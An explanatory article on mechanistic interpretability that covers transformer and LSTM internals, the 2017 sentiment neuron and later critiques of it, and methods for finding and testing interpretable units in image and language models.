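# Mechanistic interpretability: from the 2017 sentiment neuron to circuits in language models

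## The parts of a neural network and what it means to explain them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, in terms of its internal parts and the connections between them. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the steps and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers that determine what the steps compute. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore inspect every multiplication in it and still not know why it gives the answers it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this disparity between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap". The field started with image models, and most of its work now concerns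 language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Weights, activations and units

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. They stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. A unit is a slot that holds one activation, which might be 0.1 for one sentence and 3.5 for the next.

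Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a neural network to ordinary software. The weights are like a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and the activations are like the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. An engineer has to know what x stands for to understand an instruction such as "add 5 to x". Similarly, a weight that connects two units means little without knowing what the units represent.

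A language model is trained only to predict how a text continues. The usual procedure splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Some older models instead predict the next byte, which is roughly a character. Neither training procedure includes explicit targets for grammar, facts or moods. If a unit tracks one of these, it does so because that helped with prediction, and researchers have to find that unit after training.

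### Recurrent networks, transformers and two kinds of neuron

A recurrent network goes through a text one step at a time and carries a memory along with it. At each step it combines the memory with the new character, updates the memory and makes a prediction. One of the most successful designs is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose update rule Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write as

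$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$

Here $c$ is the memory vector, a list of numbers, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network recomputes $f$, $i$ and $g$ at every step. The entries of $f$ and $i$ lie between 0 and 1, and those of $g$ between −1 and 1. $f$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and $i$ sets how much of the new material $g$ is added. For example, if a memory cell holds 0.8 and $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.5$ and $g = -0.4$, its new value is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.52$. Another gate controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state, the vector from which the network computes its prediction. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported the sentiment neuron, which is one of 4,096 cells in a memory of this general kind.

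A transformer, the design behind today's main language models, keeps a separate vector at every token position, which researchers call the residual stream, and passes all of these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them rather than overwriting them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a transformer with typical dimensions for a modern model. It has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The memory in the 2017 network was the same size, but that network had a single vector for the whole text instead of one for each token.

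Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, and it does so through its neurons. A neuron in an MLP layer multiplies the residual stream $x$ by a vector of input weights, passes the resulting number through a non-linear function, and adds its output weights to the stream in proportion to what comes out:

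$$n = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = n \, w_{\text{out}}$$

This $g$ is a fixed function, unrelated to the $g$ of the LSTM. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron with a negative input adds nothing.

The word "neuron" therefore names two different objects. In the 2017 network it is a memory cell, whose value at one byte is the starting point for its value at the next. In a transformer, the network computes a neuron's value anew at every position in every layer, and that value has a lasting effect only through what it adds to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for the immediate outputs of an element-wise non-linear function, as in an MLP layer, and "unit" or "dimension"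 for any other single number. By that rule the sentiment neuron is a unit, which is also what Radford and colleagues mostly called it. The name "sentiment neuron" is still used, but a finding about memory cells in a recurrent network may not apply to MLP neurons in a transformer.

### The residual stream as a sum

Because every component adds to the stream and none replaces it, the final vector at a token position is a plain sum. Leaving out small constant terms, it is

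$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{0} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l}$$

where $x^0$ is the embedding (the vector that the model looks up for the token at that position), $a^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP layer in layer $l$. A transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads in each has 144 head terms, 12 MLP terms and one embedding, 157 vectors in all.

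Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this the usual way of looking at transformers in the field. They also showed that the heads in a layer can be treated separately. The standard description of a transformer concatenates the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and pointed out that the outcome is the same as if each head had multiplied its result by its own block and added the product independently.

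To turn the final vector into a prediction, the model first normalises it, which keeps it at a standard size. One method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product with a token's column is that token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, because only that vector can draw on the whole text so far.

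A toy model with a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "good" and "bad", shows the whole calculation. The embedding is (1, 0), the model's single attention head adds (0.5, 2), and its single MLP layer adds (−0.5, 1). The sum is (1, 3). Its root mean square is √5, about 2.24, so RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1 gives (0.45, 1.34). The unembedding column for "good" is (0, 2) and the one for "bad" is (2, 0), so the logits are 2.68 and 0.89. The logit difference is 1.79, and softmax gives "good" a probability of about 86%.

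The sum is exact, but it has two limits. First, a later component computes its output from what earlier ones have added, so the terms depend on one another, and the sum shows what each component contributed but not why. Second, normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. Without the MLP layer's contribution, the toy model's final vector would be (1.5, 2) and the divisor would drop from 2.24 to 1.77, which would change the weight of every remaining term. Researchers usually avoid this by fixing the divisor at its value for the original input, so that normalisation only rescales every term by the same factor.

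### Directions

A concept can correspond to a single unit or to a direction, which is a fixed vector in the space of activations. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image models, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, so a single neuron is the simplest case. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. In the toy model, the final vector (1, 3) extends 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If that direction stood for positive sentiment, the sentiment would depend on both numbers in the stream.

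There is little reason to expect concepts in the residual stream to line up with single numbers. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior, so its axes are arbitrary. MLP neurons form what the field calls a privileged basis, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. The LSTM's gates also act on each cell separately, so a single cell was a sensible place to look for a concept. Even then, a neuron may represent more than one concept. Under a prominent hypothesis called superposition, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting directions overlap. It is also uncertain whether every concept has a direction. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat the idea as a useful approximation in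 some settings.

### Correlated, readable, used

The claim that a unit "represents" sentiment can mean at least three things. The example of an umbrella stand in an office lobby illustrates the differences.

The number of umbrellas in an office stand correlates with rain if it tends to be higher on wet days. This correlation can be weak. If the stand holds an average of six umbrellas on wet days and four on dry days, with wide scatter around both, a single day's count is hardly better than a guess. Rain is readable from the stand if someone in a windowless room can use the count to tell wet days from dry ones, for example because it goes above ten whenever it rains and otherwise stays below three. Whether anyone in the office uses the stand this way is a separate question. Suppose the receptionist puts out a wet-floor sign when the stand fills up, while everyone else looks out of the window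 before going to lunch. If someone empties the stand on a rainy morning, the receptionist doesn't put out the sign, but the lunch plans don't change. Only the sign depended on the stand, even though everyone could have read rain from it.

To find out what a unit (or a direction) correlates with, researchers run many texts through the model and compare its activations with the texts. To test whether a concept is readable, they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. The simplest probe is a threshold on one unit, and others combine thousands of units. To find out whether the model uses the information the probe found, researchers have to intervene in its computation. One method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. The researchers then check whether the output changes. They can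 also set the activation to a value they choose.

Probes can mislead even as tests of what information can be read from a model. The classifier also learns from its training examples, and it can pick up a pattern that owes little to the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field and its vocabulary, recall that without proper experimental design, many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained model's representations. Ablation can understate a component's role, because the model may use other information to produce the same output when the component is removed. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model normally ignores the component.

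Barez and colleagues describe what a convincing single-concept neuron would look like. A neuron for "blue" would have a large activation wherever the word appears and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its value would shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Observing the neuron is enough to check its activation pattern, but checking its effect on the output requires an intervention. Radford and colleagues offered both kinds of evidence for the sentiment neuron.

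### Where the term came from and how its use widened

The sentiment neuron is about three years older than the name of the field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and the term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published on Distill from March 2020. The author note of *Zoom In*, the first article in the series, dates Olah's earliest attempts "to understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018. Olah wanted a name to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer and were then the dominant method for image models. Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain saying that "all interpretability is bullshit" at a time when doubts about saliency maps were growing.

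In 2021, after Olah and several others moved to the AI company Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. They said the aim was to reverse engineer the computations of transformers, much as a programmer might try to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

Since then the term has taken on broader meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. A looser technical use includes any work that describes a model's internals, whether or not it establishes cause and effect. The other two uses are social. Some people use the label for the work of a particular community that formed around blogs, forums and concern about the risks of advanced AI. This community often had little contact with the language researchers who had been analysing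 neural networks since at least 2016. Others now use the term for all interpretability research. The social uses produce some odd results. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the researcher Neel Nanda, in a popular 2022 guide, counted activation patching (copying an activation from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

So readers can't infer much about the strength of a result's evidence from the label "mechanistic", and researchers have tried several times to tighten its definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reserve it for causal, falsifiable explanations of the model itself. Others require a complete causal path from input to output, which Saphra and Wiegreffe note would exclude most of the field's early work. Barez and colleagues set a looser standard, requiring a study to deal with the model's internals and support its causal claims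 by intervening on them. An ordinary probe doesn't meet that standard, but it can become part of a mechanistic study if researchers change the model's activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes accordingly.

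## The sentiment neuron of 2017

Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict text would learn features useful for other tasks. They were not looking for a sentiment neuron, but they chose sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, as their main test. Earlier attempts had done worse than networks trained on labelled examples. Radford and colleagues suspected that the training text was partly to blame, since one well-known model had been trained on novels and then tested on reviews of consumer goods. So they trained their network on reviews, which are full of opinions, without giving it any sentiment labels.

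### The model and its training

The network is a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. An ordinary LSTM applies the same recurrent weights whatever character it reads, while the multiplicative version in effect has a different set for each character. In preliminary runs, the multiplicative version learned faster. The training text was 82 million Amazon product reviews written between 1996 and 2014, about 38 billion bytes. The network went through the text once, which took about a month on four graphics processors.

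By the end of training, the network scored 1.12 bits per byte. That corresponds to a typical probability of $2^{-1.12}$, or about 46%, for the byte that came next. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes would give each one a probability of 0.4%.

Such a network might keep a running estimate of sentiment because it helps with prediction. After two sentences of complaint, for example, a reviewer is more likely to write "disappointed" than "delighted". Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the estimate sits in one unit, but suggested that the LSTM's cell-by-cell gates may encourage this. They also saw the unit as a scaled-up example of the cells Karpathy and colleagues had reported in 2015, which tracked the position in a line or the inside of a quotation.

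### How an L1 penalty exposed one unit

To use the network as a sentiment classifier, Radford and colleagues fed it a review, took the final values of all 4,096 memory cells and squeezed each into the range from −1 to 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple probe that takes a weighted sum of the values and converts it into a probability:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{4096} w_i c_i\Big)$$

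Here $c_i$ is the final value of cell $i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting sets only the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged.

With 4,096 weights and only a few labelled reviews, such a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the data. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, $\sum w_i^2$, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values, $\sum |w_i|$. The choice of penalty determines whether a single strong unit stands out.

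Suppose one unit ends at +1 after positive reviews and −1 after negative ones, while 100 weaker units average only +0.1 and −0.1. The classifier needs a score of +2 for a typical positive review, and it can get there in several ways:

| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on the strong unit, 0 on the rest | 2 | 4 |
| 1 on the strong unit, 0.1 on each weak unit | 11 | 2 |
| 0 on the strong unit, 0.2 on each weak unit | 20 | 4 |

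The L2 penalty is lowest when the weight is spread across many units, because squaring penalizes one large weight more than several small ones with the same total. The L1 penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the strong unit. It also sets a unit's weight to exactly zero if using that unit would reduce the classifier's error by less than the penalty on its weight.

Radford and colleagues chose L1 regularization because it did better when labelled examples were scarce. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), says the classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units". With 11 labelled examples, the classifier matched a convolutional network trained on 6,920, and with 232 it matched the best previous system. Among the units that contributed most, the researchers found one that tracked sentiment by itself.

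The method is biased, however, because an L1 penalty drops a unit when the classifier can get the same information from another unit with a smaller weight. The few units that remain are therefore the ones needed for classification, and many of the discarded units could also represent sentiment.

### What the unit could predict

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, a classifier using all the units reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous record, held by an ensemble of 30 models, was 90.2%.

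The evidence for the single unit came from IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews. The distribution of the unit's final values on these reviews had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Radford and colleagues fitted a threshold to this value and classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%. They concluded that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

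The unit's value changes as the network reads. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shift it sharply, but it responds to more than individual words. In OpenAI's example, a sentence complains that nearly all of something "got lost in the film". The value falls after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral.

The results were weaker on other kinds of text. Radford and colleagues tried 598,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, where accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Ten thousand times as many examples improved it by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22%. A linear classifier that used only the 500,000 most frequent words and short phrases got 95.64%. One explanation they offered is that Yelp reviewers care about things like hospitality and location, which product reviews don't mention. Another is that a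 network reading byte by byte ends up focusing on the last few sentences of a long document. The network also did poorly at judging how similar two image captions are in meaning.

A sentiment unit also appeared in a second network with a slightly different parameterization of its weights. Radford and colleagues reported in a later version of the paper that this network's best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) at NVIDIA cut the training time for a network of the same design and size from a month to a few hours. Classifiers using all of that network's units still scored roughly 90 to 91% on SST and 90 to 93% on IMDB.

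### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

These accuracies show that sentiment can be read from the unit. To find out whether the unit affects the text the network generates, Radford and colleagues had to change its value.

A language model writes by picking the next byte according to its predicted probabilities, reading that byte as new input, and repeating. Radford and colleagues generated text this way with the sentiment unit fixed at +1 at every step, then at −1, and printed five random samples of each. The +1 samples included "Best hammock ever!", while a −1 sample described a blank package as "A waste of time and money."

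Radford and colleagues noted that all the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. One opens with "Great little item" and then describes how hard the item is to attach to a crib. The researchers thought the positive sentences might reflect the training text, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Ten samples are enough to show an effect but too few to measure it. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) used a much larger sample in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, a study of how easily an attacker could produce fake reviews. One of their methods was to fix the sentiment unit in a multiplicative LSTM of the same size. They gave the network 1,000 real reviews as starting points, generated 20 fakes from each, and used a separate classifier with about 96% accuracy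 to check whether each fake had the same sentiment as its original.

Fixing the unit raised the share of fakes with the right sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7% on Amazon reviews. On Yelp reviews, the share was 71.0% with the unit left free and 70.1% with it fixed, a difference within the margin of error. With the unit fixed, nearly a third of the fakes on each dataset had the wrong sentiment. This test is harder than writing from nothing, because the starting review had already put some sentiment into the network's state. Even so, OpenAI's description of the unit as "a direct dial" looks too strong.

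### What was left when the unit was deleted

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever's *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* came with the trained weights, so other researchers could examine the same network. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) examined it and trained a network of their own. In both networks, one unit stood out in the classifier's weights. The unit in the new network had the opposite sign, with high values for negative text. The sign is arbitrary, because flipping it along with the connected weights leaves the predictions unchanged.

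They then used the original weights to train three classifiers on each of four datasets. One had all the units as inputs, one had all except the sentiment unit, and one had only the sentiment unit. MR is another set of film-review sentences, and CR consists of customer reviews of products. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
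| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit barely changed accuracy, which fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three datasets and rose by 0.11 points on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest took the rise as a sign that the unit can hinder classification, but a difference of about one sentence in a thousand is too small to support that conclusion.

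The bottom row is a bigger problem for the 2017 conclusion. Radford and colleagues based their claim of "almost all" on IMDB, where the unit alone loses less than a point of accuracy. On the three sets of shorter texts, it loses about three points. On SST, the error rate rises from 8.2% to 11.5%, or about 40% more mistakes.

Next, Donnelly and Roegiest drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on those alone, and repeated this 1,000 times. The scores formed a rough bell curve. Most of the random groups did better than the sentiment unit alone, whose score fell in the lower tail. Only about 24 of the 1,000 draws would have included the sentiment unit by chance, so its presence can't explain the result.

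This is possible because 100 poor indicators can combine into a good one. If each of 100 units were right 60% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Real units make overlapping errors, so the gain is smaller. The result is good evidence that many units in the network carry information about sentiment. It doesn't show that the sentiment unit is ordinary, because it compares 100 units with one. But Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each unit separately, and they report that some other units came close to the sentiment unit's accuracy.

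Their last experiment was to add a single word to the end of each test text. They compared classifiers that read the network's final state with classifiers that read its average state over the whole text:

| Test texts | Final state | Average state |
|---|---|---|
| SST, unchanged | 91.76 | 88.03 |
| SST, "Wonderful" added | 52.17 | 89.13 |
| SST, "Terrible" added | 72.16 | 89.02 |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28 | 92.82 |
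| IMDB, one positive word added | 91.16 | 92.87 |
| IMDB, ten positive words added | 50.30 | 89.73 |

Adding one "Wonderful" lowered the final-state classifier's score close to what it would get by labeling every sentence positive, assuming half of them are. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as the texts in the other sets, and it took ten added words to lower the score as much there. The average state barely changed, because one word is a small part of a text.

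These classifiers used all 4,096 units, so the experiment shows a weakness in reading sentiment from the final state, whichever units one reads. This fits Radford and colleagues' suspicion about the last few sentences. It also fits the network's training, because the tone of the latest words is often more useful for predicting the next byte than the verdict of the whole review. Training didn't directly reward the network for making its final state a summary of the review, though the classifiers treat it as one.

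### Deleting a unit from a probe and changing it in the model

It is tempting to read the deletion table as proof that the sentiment neuron doesn't matter. But Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs and left the language model alone. If $s$ is the sentiment unit, their second classifier computes

$$p(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Big(b' + \sum_{i \neq s} w'_i c_i\Big)$$

where $b'$ and $w'_i$ are new values fitted without the unit. The cell values $c_i$ are the same as before, and the network computed them with the sentiment unit in full working order. In a recurrent network, each unit's value feeds into the updates of the other units at the next byte. Some of the sentiment in the remaining 4,095 units may therefore have come from the very unit that the classifier no longer sees.

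The experiment shows that sentiment is also stored elsewhere in the network, so it is possible to classify reviews without the sentiment unit. It does not show whether the network itself relies on the unit when predicting text. In the office example, wet coats reveal the rain just as well as the umbrella stand does, but the receptionist may still go by the stand.

The generation test does bear on use. Radford and colleagues replaced the unit's value inside the running network and let everything downstream respond:

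$$c_s \leftarrow +1 \ \text{or} \ -1 \ \text{at every step}$$

The text changed, so the unit must causally affect later computations. But forcing the unit to an extreme value for a whole review shows only that it can change the output, not how much the network relies on it when processing ordinary text. A better test would be to hold the unit at its average value while the network processes real reviews, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next byte. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest reported such a test.

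Later work suggests that other networks also often store information they don't use. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the internal representations of BERT, a transformer, and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image transformers that count objects. In middle layers, changing the activations at the positions showing the objects flipped the answer, even though probes could read little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but changing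 the activations there no longer affected the answer.

Even an ablation in the running model can leave the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests the common practice of deleting the direction a probe has found and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. After the deletion, a newly fitted probe could still recover the information. The same could happen with the sentiment neuron. A new classifier could find sentiment in the other 4,095 units, so the network might predict reviews nearly as well without the sentiment neuron, even if it normally uses that neuron.

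## How single interpretable units are found and tested

Radford and colleagues came across the sentiment neuron while inspecting a classifier's weights. Other researchers have searched for such units on purpose. Most of their methods start from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. The results are easy to understand, but they depend on which inputs the researchers tried.

### Watching a unit over running text

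The simplest method is to run text through a network and color each character according to one unit's activation. Karpathy and colleagues did this with LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. One cell's activation started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break, so it tracked the position in the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or code comments, and another rose as the code became more deeply indented.

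The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training passed error signals back through only 100 characters to save computation. Training therefore could not directly teach the network to connect opening and closing quotation marks that were further apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first developed on shorter passages and then generalized to longer ones.

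Colored text can't show whether the network uses a cell. Some indirect evidence came from comparing the LSTM with a statistical model that uses only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM had its largest advantage on characters such as closing brackets, which depend on text further back, so it must keep this information somewhere, though not necessarily in the cells shown. Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of the cells had a function this easy to describe.

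### Matching units to labelled concepts

Image models made it possible to check many units at once. In a convolutional network, the usual design for image models at the time, a unit applies the same filter at every position in the picture, so its activations form a coarse map of where some pattern occurs.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network trained without object labels to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. For each unit, the researchers took the images that activated it most and covered small patches of them, one at a time, to find which parts of the image the unit responded to. They then showed online workers those regions from 60 images and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that didn't fit.

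Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each lamp unit detecting a different type. Another 115 detected no object. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful single object for identifying a scene, so training had mostly produced detectors for objects that help to tell scenes apart.

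Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' labels with an automatic score. They assembled a set of images in which people had already marked almost 1,200 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they marked the regions $M_k(x)$ of every image $x$ where the activation was among the unit's top 0.5%. They then compared these regions with the regions $L_c(x)$ that people had labelled with concept $c$:

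$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the area that the unit's regions and the label share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, the label "lamp" covers 1,200, and 200 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 2,000 pixels, so the score is 0.1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04, which would take only 85 shared pixels in this example. This threshold is less lenient than it sounds, because a unit's regions include only its top 0.5% of positions. Even if those regions all fall within a common concept, they can cover only a small part of it.

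Bau and colleagues checked the labels by asking people whether each label described its unit's top images. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that humans had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the image set had few suitable names for simple colors and textures. A unit that detects something outside the set of concepts scores badly, no matter how consistently it detects it.

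Bau and colleagues also used the score to compare single units with random directions. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of one network, which turned each of its 256 units into a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly. Single units in this layer were therefore much easier to interpret than random directions, whereas an earlier study had found the two equally meaningful.

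### Synthesizing an input that excites a unit

If most of the boats in a set of photographs are on water, the photographs that excite a unit won't show whether it detects boats or water. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, avoid this problem by creating the image from scratch. Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the unit's activation $a$:

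$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. Without constraints, this procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit very strongly but resembles nothing in a real photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalizing sharp differences between neighboring pixels, or shifting and rotating the image slightly before every step so that only robust patterns survive. A stronger constraint makes the picture more realistic, but makes it harder to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the constraint.

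A single synthetic image can mislead too. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, optimizing them to differ from one another. Some of the images had no eyes, but the set shared a fur-like texture. Real photographs supported this broader reading. One that excited the unit showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers concluded from such cases that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

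The method suits images better than text because a pixel's value can change by a tiny amount, while a token can only be replaced with a different token.

### A unit for Spider-Man

The best-known units from this line of work are in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Goh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that neuron 244 in the next-to-last layer of one version of CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". An older image model had a unit that detected people's faces but barely responded to drawings of faces.

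Goh and colleagues compared these units with a neuron from a human brain. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, neuroscientists reported in 2005 that a neuron in the hippocampus fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. The CLIP unit is less specific, since it also responds to ordinary spiders. Still, its inputs are related by meaning. The unit can't depend on a particular visual pattern, because a photograph and a printed word have almost no pixels in common.

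### Ranking units with probes

In probing, researchers choose a concept and search for the units that represent it, rather than choosing a unit and using its top examples to work out what it represents. Radford and colleagues' L1-penalized classifier was a probe of this kind.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, combined the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, so that the probe would keep several similar units instead of just one. They trained probes for properties such as part of speech on translation and language models, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, instead set a hard limit on the number of neurons a probe could use:

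$$p(\text{concept}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i n_i\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $n_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $S$ is the set of neurons that the probe may use. A single neuron is enough to detect the concept if a probe with $k = 1$ does about as well as one with $k = 100$, but if accuracy keeps climbing with $k$, the information is spread across multiple neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 concepts on seven transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found many concepts represented by combinations of neurons that each responded to several things. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broader context, such as text in French.

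Probes can find a unit that nobody would have thought to look at, but only for a concept that somebody thought to label.

### Descriptions written by language models

Models can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to interpret by hand or with labelled datasets. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automate the task. GPT-4 received text excerpts with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate step, it received only the description and predicted the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The description's score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

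Suppose the description is "words of praise" and the excerpt is "a truly wonderful film". If the predicted activations for the four words are 0, 5, 10 and 0, and the real ones are 0, 1, 8 and 0, the correlation is 0.92. The prediction was too high for "truly" but correctly peaked at "wonderful".

Bills and colleagues produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Most descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may have no simple meaning, GPT-4 may have failed to find one, or the prediction step may have gone wrong even though the description was good.

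In 2024 the research organization Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. It trained smaller open models to write and score the descriptions. Automation on this scale makes it practical to search a whole model for neurons related to a topic. But the descriptions still start from the texts that activate each neuron most, which can mislead a language model as well as a person.

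### When another dataset contradicts the label

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly top examples can mislead. They ran sentences from several sources through BERT and picked out those with the highest activation for unit 221 in the last layer:

| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
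| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | A character takes out or hands over an object |

Anyone who had seen only the Quora sentences would have called this a unit for song titles.

To find out how common the problem is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a unit's highest-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the units and for 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

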